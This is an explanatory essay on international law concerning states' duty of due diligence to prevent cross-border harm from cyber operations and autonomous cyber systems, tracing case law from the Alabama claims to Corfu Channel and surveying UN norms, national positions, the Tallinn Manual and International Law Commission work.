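# States' duty of due diligence for cross-border harm from autonomous cyber systems

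## What does due diligence mean in international law?

In international law, due diligence is the reasonable care that a state must take to prevent, stop or limit harm to other states. If a government learns that a gang is raiding a neighbouring country from its territory, it must do what a government in its position reasonably can to stop the raids. If it makes a proper effort and the gang still gets through, it has met its duty. Lawyers developed this idea in disputes over warships, foreign residents and factory smoke. Since the early 2010s, governments and scholars have been arguing over how it applies to computer networks, where the harm may come from a criminal group, a rented server or a program that nobody is controlling at the time.

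In international law, a state exercises due diligence to protect others, unlike a company, which protects itself by carrying out due diligence before it buys another business. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, calls the conceptual distance between the two uses of the term "gaping".

### Custom, wrongful acts and duties of effort

Treaties impose duties of care in particular fields, such as the protection of embassies or of the sea, but no treaty imposes a general duty on every state to prevent harm to other states from its territory. Such a duty has to come from customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*, and it distinguishes legal custom from courtesy. For example, governments almost always roll out a red carpet for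 visiting presidents as a courtesy, but they refrain from putting them on trial because they believe the law forbids it.

Lawyers use court judgments as evidence of customary international law, but the judgments do not create it. A decision of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, binds only the states in that case. Much of the history of due diligence consists of such judgments, so the distinction matters here.

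A state breaks international law when it commits an "internationally wrongful act". Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, takes the two-part test for such an act from articles drafted by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. An action or omission must be attributable to the state, and it must breach an obligation that the state owes. An army's cyber operation is attributable to the state because an army is a state organ, meaning a body that is part of the state. An operation by patriotic hackers or criminals acting on their own initiative is not attributable to the state, so it generally doesn't breach international law, however much damage it does.

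Due diligence matters most in that gap because it concerns the government's own failure to respond to the hack. Nobody has to show that the hackers worked for the state. A police force or ministry that failed to act on a warning is already a state organ, so the only remaining question is whether its inaction breached a duty of care. Besson places this kind of responsibility between strict responsibility for whatever a state's nationals do and responsibility only for what its officials do. All three developed gradually and at times overlapped.

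Due diligence is an obligation of conduct rather than result. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations contains both kinds of obligation. The rule that a host state's agents may not enter an embassy without consent is an obligation of result, so the state is in breach if they enter, no matter how careful everyone was. The host state must also take "all appropriate steps" to protect the embassy against intruders, which is an obligation of conduct. If it posts a sensible guard and a determined mob still breaks in, it may have met this obligation.

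Due diligence fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the law of state responsibility. The ILC deliberately left fault out of its general test, so a state can commit a wrongful act without intent or carelessness. Ridings (2025), who leads the ILC's current project on the subject, asks in *Due Diligence in International Law* whether due diligence brings fault "through the back door". Another ILC member, Oyarzábal (2026), addresses the related question of how a duty aimed at a result can be one of conduct in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. Oyarzábal argues that where the underlying rule specifies what care a state must take, taking that care is the result the rule requires. This seems right, but a court must still decide what care the rule required, and that is very like judging negligence.

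### Five cases

The idea of due diligence is much older than the case law. Besson finds that rulers in the ancient world answered for harm they had negligently failed to prevent, for instance when pirates attacked foreigners in their harbours. In the Middle Ages, a whole clan or group tended to answer for what any member did, whether or not anyone had been negligent. Hugo Grotius and other writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries brought negligence back by treating the sovereign like a private person under Roman law, liable only for personal fault. Emer de Vattel (1758) was the first to state clearly that a *state* owes a duty of care over what its subjects do to others. Late nineteenth-century theorists tried to abandon the notion that a state could be negligent. It survived largely because arbitrators trained in Anglo-American law, where negligence was commonly used, kept applying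 it in disputes over neutrality and the treatment of foreigners, as Ridings (2024) recounts in *La diligence due en droit international*.

The most famous of those disputes concerned the *Alabama*, a ship built in Liverpool during the American Civil War. US diplomats warned the British government, which was neutral, that the ship was meant for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, but the order to detain it came too late. The *Alabama* sailed to the Azores, took on weapons from two other ships sent from Britain, and reportedly went on to capture and destroy seventy American vessels. Britain and the United States sent the claims to five arbitrators. The Tribunal of Arbitration, in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872), held that Britain had failed to use due diligence, and by four votes to one it awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

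The tribunal held that a neutral's diligence had to be "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure created for the warring sides. Britain could not excuse itself by arguing that its own laws gave it too little power to act. The tribunal also faulted British colonies for later admitting the *Alabama* to their ports when they should have proceeded against her. The less famous *Shenandoah* is the most instructive case, because the ship and her purpose stayed the same while the conduct of the British authorities changed. She left London as a merchant ship and became a Confederate cruiser near Madeira, and the arbitrators unanimously found no lack of care by Britain up to then. She later secretly recruited men in Melbourne, where officials negligently failed to prevent it. By three votes to two, the tribunal held Britain responsible for everything she did after leaving that port.

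The award is weaker evidence of customary law than its fame suggests. The arbitrators applied three rules that the two governments had written into the Treaty of Washington for this arbitration. According to a history of the period titled *The Treaty of Washington*, Britain stated in the treaty that it did not accept these rules as the law in force during the war.

In the next case, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), the United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The dispute arose after an American general, Leonard Wood, visited the island in 1906. The United States relied on Spain's discovery of the island and its 1898 cession of the Philippines, while the Netherlands relied on agreements with local princes and on authority exercised since 1677 or earlier. The sole arbitrator,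 Max Huber, decided for the Netherlands. He reasoned that sovereignty over territory is an exclusive right to act as a state there, and that this right carries a matching duty to protect the rights of other states within that territory. Later lawyers often cite this statement as the theoretical root of due diligence, although Huber made it while deciding who owned the island, and neither government had accused the other of failing to protect anyone.

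*Trail Smelter* concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide emissions drifted south and damaged crops and forests in the US state of Washington. In 1941 the arbitrators held Canada responsible and imposed operating controls on the plant. They reasoned that a state has ["a duty to protect other states against injurious acts by individuals"](Coco and de Souza Dias) within its jurisdiction.

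Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, trace the no-harm rule back at least to that sentence. The tribunal did not base its decision on a finding that Canada had been careless, so the case is better authority for the existence of a duty than for how much care the duty requires.

The best-known wording of the duty comes from *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ's first judgment on the merits of a case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait off Corfu, and sailors died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it inferred from the circumstances that Albania knew of them. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn anyone, because a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that infringe other states' rights. (It also held that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty by later sweeping the strait for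 mines without Albania's consent.) UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment: the state knows of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state has a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

In November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Iranian authorities knew of the danger and had the means to intervene, but did nothing. The ICJ held in 1980 that Iran was responsible for this failure even though the militants were not yet acting for the state. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, the Court treated it as Iran's own act. UNIDIR presents the case as an extension of *Corfu Channel*, and the reasoning is similar. But the Court could rely on specific treaty duties to protect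 diplomats, so the judgment gives only indirect support to a duty covering everything that happens on a state's territory.

### Two rules that lawyers often run together

Two separate obligations come out of this history, and they catch different things.

| | Corfu Channel rule | No-harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The state knows that someone is using its territory for the act | An activity under the state's jurisdiction or control creates a risk of significant cross-border harm |
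| Kind of harm | Injury to another state's legal rights | Significant harm to people, property or the environment |
| Must the underlying act violate a right? | Yes | No, the activity may be entirely lawful |

Suppose a faulty update causes a company's legal internet-scanning service to crash hospital systems in a neighboring country. If nobody has violated that country's rights, the Corfu Channel rule does not apply, but the no-harm rule may well apply, provided that it covers this kind of harm. Now suppose a foreign intelligence service uses rented servers in a third country to tamper with another state's election records. The operation causes no physical damage, but it may violate the victim state's rights. If it does, and the third country knows about the operation, the Corfu Channel rule applies to that country.

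The no-harm rule covers lawful activities because the ILC wanted a rule for harm that its work on state responsibility did not adequately address. That work dealt with wrongful conduct, but a state can lawfully run a nuclear plant or launch a spacecraft and still injure its neighbours. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes how the ILC opened a separate topic for such cases in 1978 and tried to balance a state's freedom to act against its duty not to injure. The resulting draft articles of 2001 require the state of origin (the state from which the harm comes) to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm or at least minimise the risk.

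The requirement that an act violate another state's rights is hard to apply to private persons, because most rules of international law bind only states. On a strict reading, a criminal gang that attacks a foreign power grid breaches no international obligation of its own. If the *Corfu Channel* rule covered only internationally wrongful acts, it would therefore miss private hackers, the group governments most want it to cover. Coco and de Souza Dias avoid this problem by reading the Court's words more broadly, to mean that most acts contrary to the rights of other states are internationally wrongful acts but some are not. This reading fits *Corfu Channel* itself, where the Court held Albania responsible without knowing whether a state had laid the mines.

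Governments and courts do not always distinguish between the two rules. Coco and de Souza Dias note that the ICJ has traced both to a wider principle of prevention. Ridings found that states used "no-harm", "prevention" and "due diligence" in overlapping and inconsistent ways in their submissions on climate change. Oyarzábal proposes a layered scheme, which the ILC has not adopted, in which no-harm is the broad foundation, prevention is its detailed environmental version, and due diligence is the measure of compliance.

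### A principle, an obligation or a standard of care

Lawyers also disagree about what sort of thing due diligence is. UNIDIR distinguishes three readings. The first treats it as a principle of international law, a broad proposition like Huber's about sovereignty, from which courts can derive more specific duties. A principle extends easily to new technology but gives governments little practical guidance. The second treats it as an obligation in its own right, roughly identical to the Corfu Channel rule, so that a state can breach "due diligence" as such. The third treats it as a standard of care attached to other obligations. It sets how hard a state must try to protect whatever the other obligation covers. Negligence works in a similar way in many national legal systems, where a court must find that a driver owed someone a duty before it asks whether the driver was careless.

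Coco and de Souza Dias argue that due diligence is a standard of care, and according to Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, scholarly opinion has moved toward that view over several decades. The ICJ likewise described due diligence in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change as a standard of conduct whose content depends on the circumstances and may change over time. However, Ridings observes that many governments have returned to the *Corfu Channel* wording when explaining how international law applies in cyberspace, and treat due diligence as a free-standing obligation.

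The older cases mostly favour the standard-of-care reading. Britain owed the United States the duties of a neutral, and Iran had a duty to protect the US embassy. In each case, the question was whether the government had tried hard enough to meet its obligations. *Corfu Channel* fits this reading less well, because the Court based the duty on nothing more specific than "well-recognized" principles.

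A state that fails to take the required care breaks international law whether due diligence is read as an obligation or as a standard of care. The two readings differ in what must be proved. Someone who thinks of due diligence as a single obligation will ask whether states have accepted a rule of "cyber due diligence" and, if they have not, may conclude that no duty exists. Coco and de Souza Dias object to this "all-or-nothing" framing. They ask instead which existing duties to protect others cover what happens on computer networks, and they count at least four sets: the Corfu Channel rule, the no-harm rule, human rights obligations and the law of armed conflict.

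### Software that acts without a human directing each step

Autonomous cyber systems also need a definition, and writers have proposed many. Schmitt adopts one by Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga, under which a system operates autonomously when it performs a task "without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator". Its behaviour results from its design, its programming and its interaction with its environment. An autonomous cyber capability is one that performs some significant function with a significant degree of this autonomy. What counts as significant varies between systems, so the category has no sharp boundary.

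Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) deliberately left AI out of the definition in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* to cover the widest range of legal problems, including those that quite simple programs cause. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and as a property of particular functions, so a program can be highly autonomous in choosing targets and not at all autonomous in gaining access.

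A common shorthand describes the human's role in a system. With a human "in the loop", a person takes part in its operation, for example by approving each action. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", the system runs with no human involvement. Schmitt counts most on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems as autonomous, but not those with a human in the loop.

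An intrusion-prevention tool is usually an on-the-loop system. It inspects traffic entering a network and blocks apparent attacks far faster than a person could, while staff review its decisions and can overrule them. Schmitt classes it as a passive defence because it works inside the network it protects. It is therefore unlikely to harm anyone abroad, unlike a tool that "hacks back" into the attacker's machines.

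A self-spreading worm normally operates without human control once somebody has released it. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, also shows why autonomy is a property of a system's individual functions. Liivoja and Väljataga recount that it needed human help to reach the plant's computers, but then manipulated data without live instructions from its makers.

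An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding a way into a test network. Its place on the scale can change, because the same agent can run with a person approving every command, with a person watching a log, or unattended. It falls outside Schmitt's category only when a person approves every command. The agent also differs from the worm in a way that the loop vocabulary does not capture. A worm's programmers write its possible actions into the code before they release it, so an expert with the code can work out in advance most of what it will try. An agent's operator sets the goal and the limits, and the model chooses the steps in response to what it finds.

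## Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

No international court has ruled on whether a state must stop harmful cyber operations from leaving its territory. The answer depends on customary international law, and the evidence is mostly government statements. These are reports negotiated at the United Nations and national positions, in which each government explains how it thinks international law applies to computer networks.

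### What "voluntary" means in norm 13(c)

In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts, a panel of officials from a limited number of states, agreed on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), as UNIDIR quotes it, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information and communications technologies. The group called the norms voluntary and non-binding, and the General Assembly endorsed its report by consensus.

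A later group, with experts from 25 states including the five permanent members of the Security Council, explained the norm in 2021. It said that a state that knows of an act the norm covers, or is notified of one in good faith, should take "all appropriate and reasonably available and feasible steps" to detect, investigate and address it (quoted in Kenny 2023). This applies whether the operation starts in the state's territory or only passes through it.

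Because norm 13(c) is voluntary, a state does not break international law merely by disregarding it, but customary law may already require the same thing. Bribery, for example, is still a crime when a company promises in a voluntary code not to bribe officials. The 2021 experts wrote that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other". Canada stated in a footnote to its 2022 position that the UN consensus on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule, and that it is still studying whether one exists. The footnote appears in *Due diligence*, an online collection of government statements maintained by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia.

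Sceptics treat the label "non-binding" as evidence against a customary rule. The British government reasoned in 2021 that because states refer to a non-binding norm, there is "not yet State practice sufficient" to establish a customary rule specific to cyberspace. Kenny goes further and argues that the consensus reports show that states do not consider themselves bound.

That inference fails for at least three members of the 2021 group. Estonia, Norway and Romania joined the consensus, yet each described the duty as existing law in the official compendium of national statements that accompanied it. Norway called it a "customary international law obligation". These governments evidently saw no contradiction between the two positions. The consensus shows that the 25 states did not agree on a binding rule, but it does not show that they agreed there is none.

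Kenny also stresses that norm 13(c) is in the part of the reports about norms, well apart from the part about law. The separation is less clear than that, because the 2015 group wrote, among its views on how international law applies, that states "should seek to ensure that their territory is not used by non-State actors" for wrongful cyber acts. This sentence still uses "should", so it proves little by itself, but Japan cites it, together with norm 13(c), as related to a legal obligation.

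From 2021 to 2025 the discussion continued in a working group open to every UN member. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, record that France, Thailand, Denmark, Japan and Czechia described due diligence there as an obligation, while the United Kingdom wanted to treat it under the voluntary norms. The European Union, speaking for 38 states, asked the group to discuss it as a matter of law. The members could not agree on whether the duty binds states or on what it would require. In their final report they only listed it among the topics on which they had exchanged views.

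Similarly, an earlier working group's first draft report contained language on due diligence, but the chair moved it to a separate summary of points too controversial for the main text. This is better evidence that states disagreed about a binding duty than that they rejected one, because any determined minority can keep language out of a consensus text. Kenny, however, treats the move as further proof of rejection.

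### What governments say about their own obligations

CCDCOE quotes 24 individual states. Read for what each text actually commits its government to, they divide like this:

| View of the duty in cyberspace | States, with the year of the statement |
|---|---|
| It binds | Austria (2024), Costa Rica (2023), Czechia (2024), Denmark (2023), Estonia (2021), France (2019), Germany (2021), Ireland (2023), Italy (2021), Japan (2021), Netherlands (2019), Norway (2021), Romania (2021), Sweden (2022), Switzerland (2021) |
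| No binding rule established | Israel (2020), New Zealand (2020), United Kingdom (2021), United States (2021) |
| No clear commitment | Australia (2020), Canada (2022), China (2021), Poland (2022), Singapore (2021) |

New Zealand issued a newer position in 2025, so its entry records what it thought in 2020.

The fifteen governments in the top row all treat the duty as law, though they word it differently. France calls it "a customary obligation for States", and Switzerland considers it "part of customary international law and applicable to cyberspace". The Netherlands calls it "an obligation in its own right" but concedes that not every country agrees. Germany describes the principle as widely recognised and applies it to cyber operations. Japan values the duty because an injured state can invoke it even when nobody can prove which state, if any, was behind an attack.

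Denmark and Switzerland also hold that a breach of the duty may entitle the injured state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state comply. Because countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach of a legal obligation, these statements are fairly strong evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that the duty is legally binding.

CCDCOE's lists are less reliable than the texts it collects. It counts Australia among the supporters of a binding duty, although Australia wrote only that a state "should take reasonable steps" against wrongful acts it knows about and can stop. It places Canada among those who treat the duty as a voluntary norm, despite Canada's footnote. Its list of supporters also omits Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland and Romania, though it quotes all five as accepting an obligation.

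The sceptical governments differ in what they dispute. The United Kingdom and New Zealand doubted that a *cyber-specific* rule had formed, but neither said whether the general rule from *Corfu Channel*, a case the United Kingdom brought, already applies in cyberspace. Israel addressed that possibility, arguing that lawyers should be careful about applying rules from environmental law to cyberspace. A state usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, it argued, whereas networks are mostly private and decentralised. Israel also observed that cooperation between national computer emergency teams is voluntary.

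The American denial is the broadest and the oddest. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed for a *general* obligation of due diligence. In the next sentence it said that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It did not explain whether this "must" comes from law or policy. If it comes from law, the United States accepts a narrower duty that begins when a state is notified. If it comes from policy, the sentence adds little to norm 13(c).

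China's position is ambiguous in another way. In a 2021 paper on sovereignty, it wrote that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory, or facilities and data under its government's control, to serve cyber activities that "undermine national security or interests". A state's interests extend much further than its legal rights, so this duty could be very wide. But China mentions neither custom nor due diligence, and it argued for new binding rules in the UN working group, so it may have been describing the law it wants. Argentina is clearer. Kenny quotes its statement that international law contains "no obligation of due diligence when it comes to cybersecurity".

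The balance shifted in January 2024, when the African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a common position that affirms the Corfu Channel rule and applies it to cyberspace as a binding obligation of conduct. Together with the fifteen states in the table, and with Finland and Thailand, which have each described the duty as an obligation, that makes 72 governments, more than a third of the UN's membership. A regional text is weaker evidence than 55 separate statements would be, because some members may have given the matter little thought. Even so, Kenny's description of the supporters as "mostly European", which was fair in 2023, is no longer accurate.

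Further support is harder to count. Coco and de Souza Dias found that South Korea, the Dominican Republic and several Latin American states had made statements similar to the Dutch one. The European Union adopted a common declaration on international law in cyberspace later in 2024. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it had already called on every country to exercise due diligence against malicious operations from its territory, "consistent with international law". Kenny rightly objects that this phrase does not assert a legal obligation.

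Nearly all of these governments are referring to the Corfu Channel rule. Costa Rica is unusual in accepting the no-harm rule as a separate obligation and extending it to non-physical harm. Norway comes close, since it applies the duty to any hazardous activity that creates a risk of cross-border harm. Czechia, Denmark and Italy use the language of significant harm but connect it to the "legally protected interests" of other states.

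If a company's lawfully operated AI agent accidentally enters foreign networks, the injured state may have only the no-harm rule to rely on, and far fewer governments have accepted that rule for cyberspace.

### Does cyberspace need a rule of its own?

Kenny argues that the growing number of supportive statements cannot make up for a missing rule. Kenny reads due diligence as a standard of care and holds that the ICJ always identifies a rule for the field in question before it asks how much care is due. In *Corfu Channel*, Kenny argues, that rule was the right of ships to innocent passage. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over their shared river, it was a river treaty read together with environmental custom. The Court also cautioned, in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, that its account of the duty to prevent genocide did not "establish a general jurisprudence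 applicable to all cases".

If every field needs its own rule, then a rule for cyberspace must be proved by the ordinary tests for custom. The ICJ has required practice that is "both extensive and virtually uniform", including the practice of states whose interests are specially affected. Kenny finds nothing close to this. Governments and companies constantly deal with malicious traffic, but Kenny knows of no case in which a government acted because it believed international law obliged it to. The states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not recognise the duty, and several of them, including the United States and the United Kingdom, openly conduct operations on foreign networks.

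Kenny also argues that it would be absurd to infer a general duty of care covering everything that happens on a state's territory. A government that negligently lets its banks collapse can set off a global financial crisis, yet only non-binding standards govern that negligence. If a general duty already existed, diplomats would not have spent decades trying to negotiate such duties field by field.

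Coco and de Souza Dias put the burden of proof on those who deny that the duty applies in cyberspace. In their view, rules of general international law apply to every kind of activity unless an exception or a more specific rule displaces them. They cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court applied the UN Charter's rules on force even though those rules mention no particular weapon. They find no evidence that states have exempted cyberspace from their existing duties, and some evidence that those duties apply there. In 2011, for example, the Council of Europe recommended that its member states apply the no-harm principle to the internet, and an accompanying memorandum referred to reasonable measures against significant cross-border disruptions.

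The answer depends on whether the duty was already a general one. A general duty binds a state in cyberspace even if its government has said nothing about cyberspace, while a duty that covered only particular fields would leave that state free.

Coco and de Souza Dias have the stronger argument on the Corfu Channel rule. The ICJ based Albania's duty to warn shipping on three principles, and it listed the freedom of maritime communication separately from every state's obligation not to let others use its territory against the rights of other states. The wording of that obligation doesn't limit it to the sea. Kenny quotes Heathcote's view that states owe each other this care only in relation to established rights. That is probably correct, but it doesn't help the sceptics much. States agree that the ban on intervening in each other's affairs applies in cyberspace, so the rule has at least one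 established right to protect there.

Kenny's objection has more force against the no-harm rule. The ICJ recognised a general obligation to prevent cross-border damage as part of "the corpus of international law relating to the environment", and *Trail Smelter* concerned fumes. Courts could extend the reasoning to corrupted data or a crashed hospital network, but that would be a new step, and governments have so far given it only modest support.

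The evidence from state practice is also mixed. Offensive operations abroad are weaker evidence than Kenny suggests, since they show how a state treats foreign networks and reveal little about how it responds when someone misuses its own. "Specially affected" states should also include victims of attacks, such as Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency after ransomware crippled its government in 2022. But no government seems ever to have taken down a server and announced that international law required it, which is a real weakness in the case for the duty.

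Official statements can count as practice, and Ridings speaks of "evolving State practice" when discussing the national positions. But statements are easy to make, and as Kenny points out, a government may publish one to influence the law without believing that it describes existing law.

Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, takes a middle course, starting from the general rule and then checking it against what states do and say about cyberspace. He treats harm prevention as a general customary rule. Because the usual inductive search for state practice has limits in a new field, he complements it with deduction from that rule. The deduction must still pass a threshold, so evidence that states accept the rule in cyberspace remains necessary.

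Kreuzer finds momentum towards acceptance of the duty, but also pushback from governments that worry about over-securitisation or their capacity to comply. Kreuzer finds widespread support for a duty to act against ongoing or imminent operations, but only the beginnings of a duty to notify other states. Kreuzer reads the UN reports as endorsing the rule, but criticises them for using "should" where a legal text would use "must".

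This combined method seems the most convincing of the three because it neither requires states to develop a new custom for every technology nor assumes that a rule about minefields or smelters must apply unchanged. Its weakness is that lawyers have no agreed measure of how much acceptance by states is needed to supplement the general rule. Someone who requires as much acceptance as Kenny does will still conclude that the duty doesn't bind states in cyberspace.

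Suppose the police in one country learn that a self-spreading program on local servers is shutting down hospitals abroad, and they do nothing. In Kenny's view, their state has ignored a voluntary norm, and the injured state can complain but cannot claim a breach of any cyber-specific duty of care. In Coco and de Souza Dias's view, the state has breached the Corfu Channel rule if the attack is contrary to the injured state's rights. Kreuzer's method leads to much the same result, with more confidence, because states most widely support the duty when a state fails to act against a known, ongoing operation.

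The choice of method also affects dissenting states. A state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming can generally stay outside it. Israel could make that argument if cyber due diligence is a new custom, but not if it is the 1949 rule applied to new technology, because its objection would then have come about seventy years too late.

### The authority of the Tallinn Manual

Much of this debate began with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Schmitt, in which a group of experts tried to set out all the international law that applies to cyber operations. Under its Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such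 operations.

The manual is not a treaty, and no government has to follow it. The experts wrote it under CCDCOE's auspices but in a personal capacity, so its rules are not NATO policy either. The ICJ's Statute allows the Court to consult the writings of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law. An expert manual belongs in that category, so it can be good evidence of a rule that exists independently but cannot create one.

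Kenny doubts that the Tallinn Manual is good evidence that the duty of due diligence binds states in cyberspace. The first edition, in 2013, recorded significant disagreement among the experts about the duty. In 2015 Schmitt acknowledged extensive opposition from states and urged them to accept the duty anyway. The second edition, in 2017, presented it as existing law, although Kenny thinks little had changed since 2015. Kenny also objects to the composition of the expert group, and complains that other writers weigh its conclusions against UN consensus reports as if the two had equal standing.

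Coco and de Souza Dias agree with the manual that states are bound, but they think its experts merged the *Corfu Channel* rule with the no-harm rule. Rule 6 takes its requirement of serious consequences from the no-harm rule and its requirement that an operation affect another state's rights from *Corfu Channel*. Because an injured state has to satisfy both conditions, Rule 6 as written imposes a narrower duty than either of the older rules would.

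The manual's influence has come mainly through governments. Ireland cites Rule 7 in its national position, and the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Sweden all use the phrase "serious adverse consequences" or something very close to it. When a government adopts the experts' wording as its own view of the law, its statement is evidence of *opinio juris*, regardless of who first wrote the words. Governments do not always follow the experts, however. France accepts a binding duty of due diligence, but expressly rejects the view of most of the experts on when a state may use force in self-defence against hackers operating from another country.

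### The International Law Commission takes up the question

The ILC may eventually narrow the disagreement. It put due diligence on its long-term programme in 2024. In May 2025 it made this an active topic and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts reports for the others to debate. The General Assembly took note of this in December 2025.

Ridings's first report, dated 4 March 2026, surveys the history of due diligence since the late nineteenth century, the ILC's earlier work, and recent developments in environmental, human rights, humanitarian and cyber law. It leaves open the legal character of due diligence. According to UNIDIR, Ridings proposes to look for elements common to general international law and to special fields, potentially including cyberspace.

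The members debated the report in July 2026. Oyarzábal agreed that it was too early to take a categorical position and said due diligence obligations in cyberspace were still contested. He warned against using environmental law as a template, even though it offers the most detailed practice, because rules shaped by one field may fit another only "through distortion". This is close to Israel's argument, but Oyarzábal drew a milder conclusion from it. He asked Ridings to compare the fields systematically, with particular attention to cyberspace, and to collect practice from every region.

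He also raised a problem that is easy to miss in the territorial wording of *Corfu Channel*. If the duty follows from sovereignty over land, it is hard to apply to operations that pass through rented servers in several countries at once. The ILC will have to decide whether due diligence concerns territory or, more broadly, how states should behave towards one another. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, attempted a similar comparison across fields, but its work ended, according to Oyarzábal, for lack of a workable method.

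Governments have yet to shape the project much. The ILC listed no written comments from them as of late May 2026, before its members had debated the first report. In early July, UNIDIR brought Ridings together with cyber diplomats in Geneva. UNIDIR's announcement, *Due diligence in cyberspace* (2026), lists the duty's legal status first among the questions on which states still differ. The ILC cannot impose an answer, because its texts bind states only if states adopt them in a treaty or already accept the content as custom. But courts often rely on its work to determine customary law, and a government that disagrees with it will have to explain why in more detail than most sceptics have so far.

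## What harm is serious enough?

No government can act on every nuisance that leaves its networks, so each of the two rules needs a way to exclude minor harm. The Corfu Channel rule covers only acts contrary to another state's rights. The no-harm rule applies only when the harm is serious enough. Lawyers developed that test for fumes, floods and chemical spills, and it fits a wiped database or a stolen file less well.

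### "Significant" harm in the 2001 Articles

The fullest version of the test is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Article 1 covers lawful activities that involve a risk of "significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". Under Article 2, the harm must be to persons, property or the environment. It is transboundary if it occurs in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control, even if the two states share no border.

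"Significant" harm must be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". The ILC required a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property or farming, measurable by objective standards. It admitted that the word is ambiguous and that its meaning can change as people come to value a resource more. A hospital that kept paper files in 1980 could have lost its computer for a week without much trouble, but the same loss today might close its emergency department.

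The Articles apply before any harm occurs, so they also need a test for risk. The ILC's test combines the probability of an accident with its severity. A high probability of significant harm qualifies, and so does a low probability of disastrous harm. A company's scanning program that regularly crashes old hospital equipment abroad may therefore qualify, as may a laboratory's self-spreading program that will probably never escape but could shut down a power grid. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping a single foreign factory would not.

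The ILC judged risk from the position of a properly informed observer, so it doesn't matter if an operator underestimated the danger. An activity can also become risky after it starts. The ILC's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake weakens, and the discovery of a flaw in widely used software could have a similar effect. Kreuzer argues that general risks count too, such as the risk that some criminal group will misuse local servers. States are supposed to pass laws against such dangers before anyone can identify the criminal, but far-fetched scenarios fall outside the duty.

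### Does the harm have to be physical?

The "physical consequences" requirement is the hardest to apply. An activity must have physical effects across a border, and those effects must lead to significant harm. Financial loss can therefore count if it has a physical cause, as when a smelter's fumes ruin a farmer's crop. A program that erases the farmer's accounts might cause just as much financial loss, but it is hard to identify any physical effect.

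The ILC also required the harm to arise from the nature of the activity itself. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the Articles cover the risk that the explosives go off by accident, but not the deliberate use of the weapons, because storing them does not mean that anyone will fire them. A June 2001 draft expressly excluded consequences that flow "from an intervening policy decision", but the final version omits these words (International Law Commission, 2001). On this reasoning, a worm escaping from a laboratory is like the stockpile exploding, while hackers deliberately using a stolen tool is like someone firing the weapons. The Articles would thus fit an accident with an autonomous cyber system better than a deliberate attack, even without the word "physical".

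Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the ILC chose the limit to physical consequences for its own project and that it does not restrict customary law. The ILC's explanation supports them. The commission adopted the limit to keep the topic "within a manageable scope", and it meant to exclude harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. In 1983 its special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, had written that the topic was never meant to be confined to ecological questions. Coco and de Souza Dias also point out that the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators relied on earlier cases about weapons and the treatment of foreigners.

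According to Kreuzer, the Netherlands told the ILC during the drafting that "physical" might be too narrow. Kreuzer adds that states had accepted duties concerning non-physical harm long before. For example, a 1927 convention required them to operate radio stations, as far as possible, without interfering with other countries' signals.

Costa Rica extends the no-harm rule to non-physical harm and expressly includes harm "caused through or to ICTs" (information and communications technologies). It gives online incitement and disinformation campaigns that harm individuals as examples, and cites a 1936 convention on broadcasting in support.

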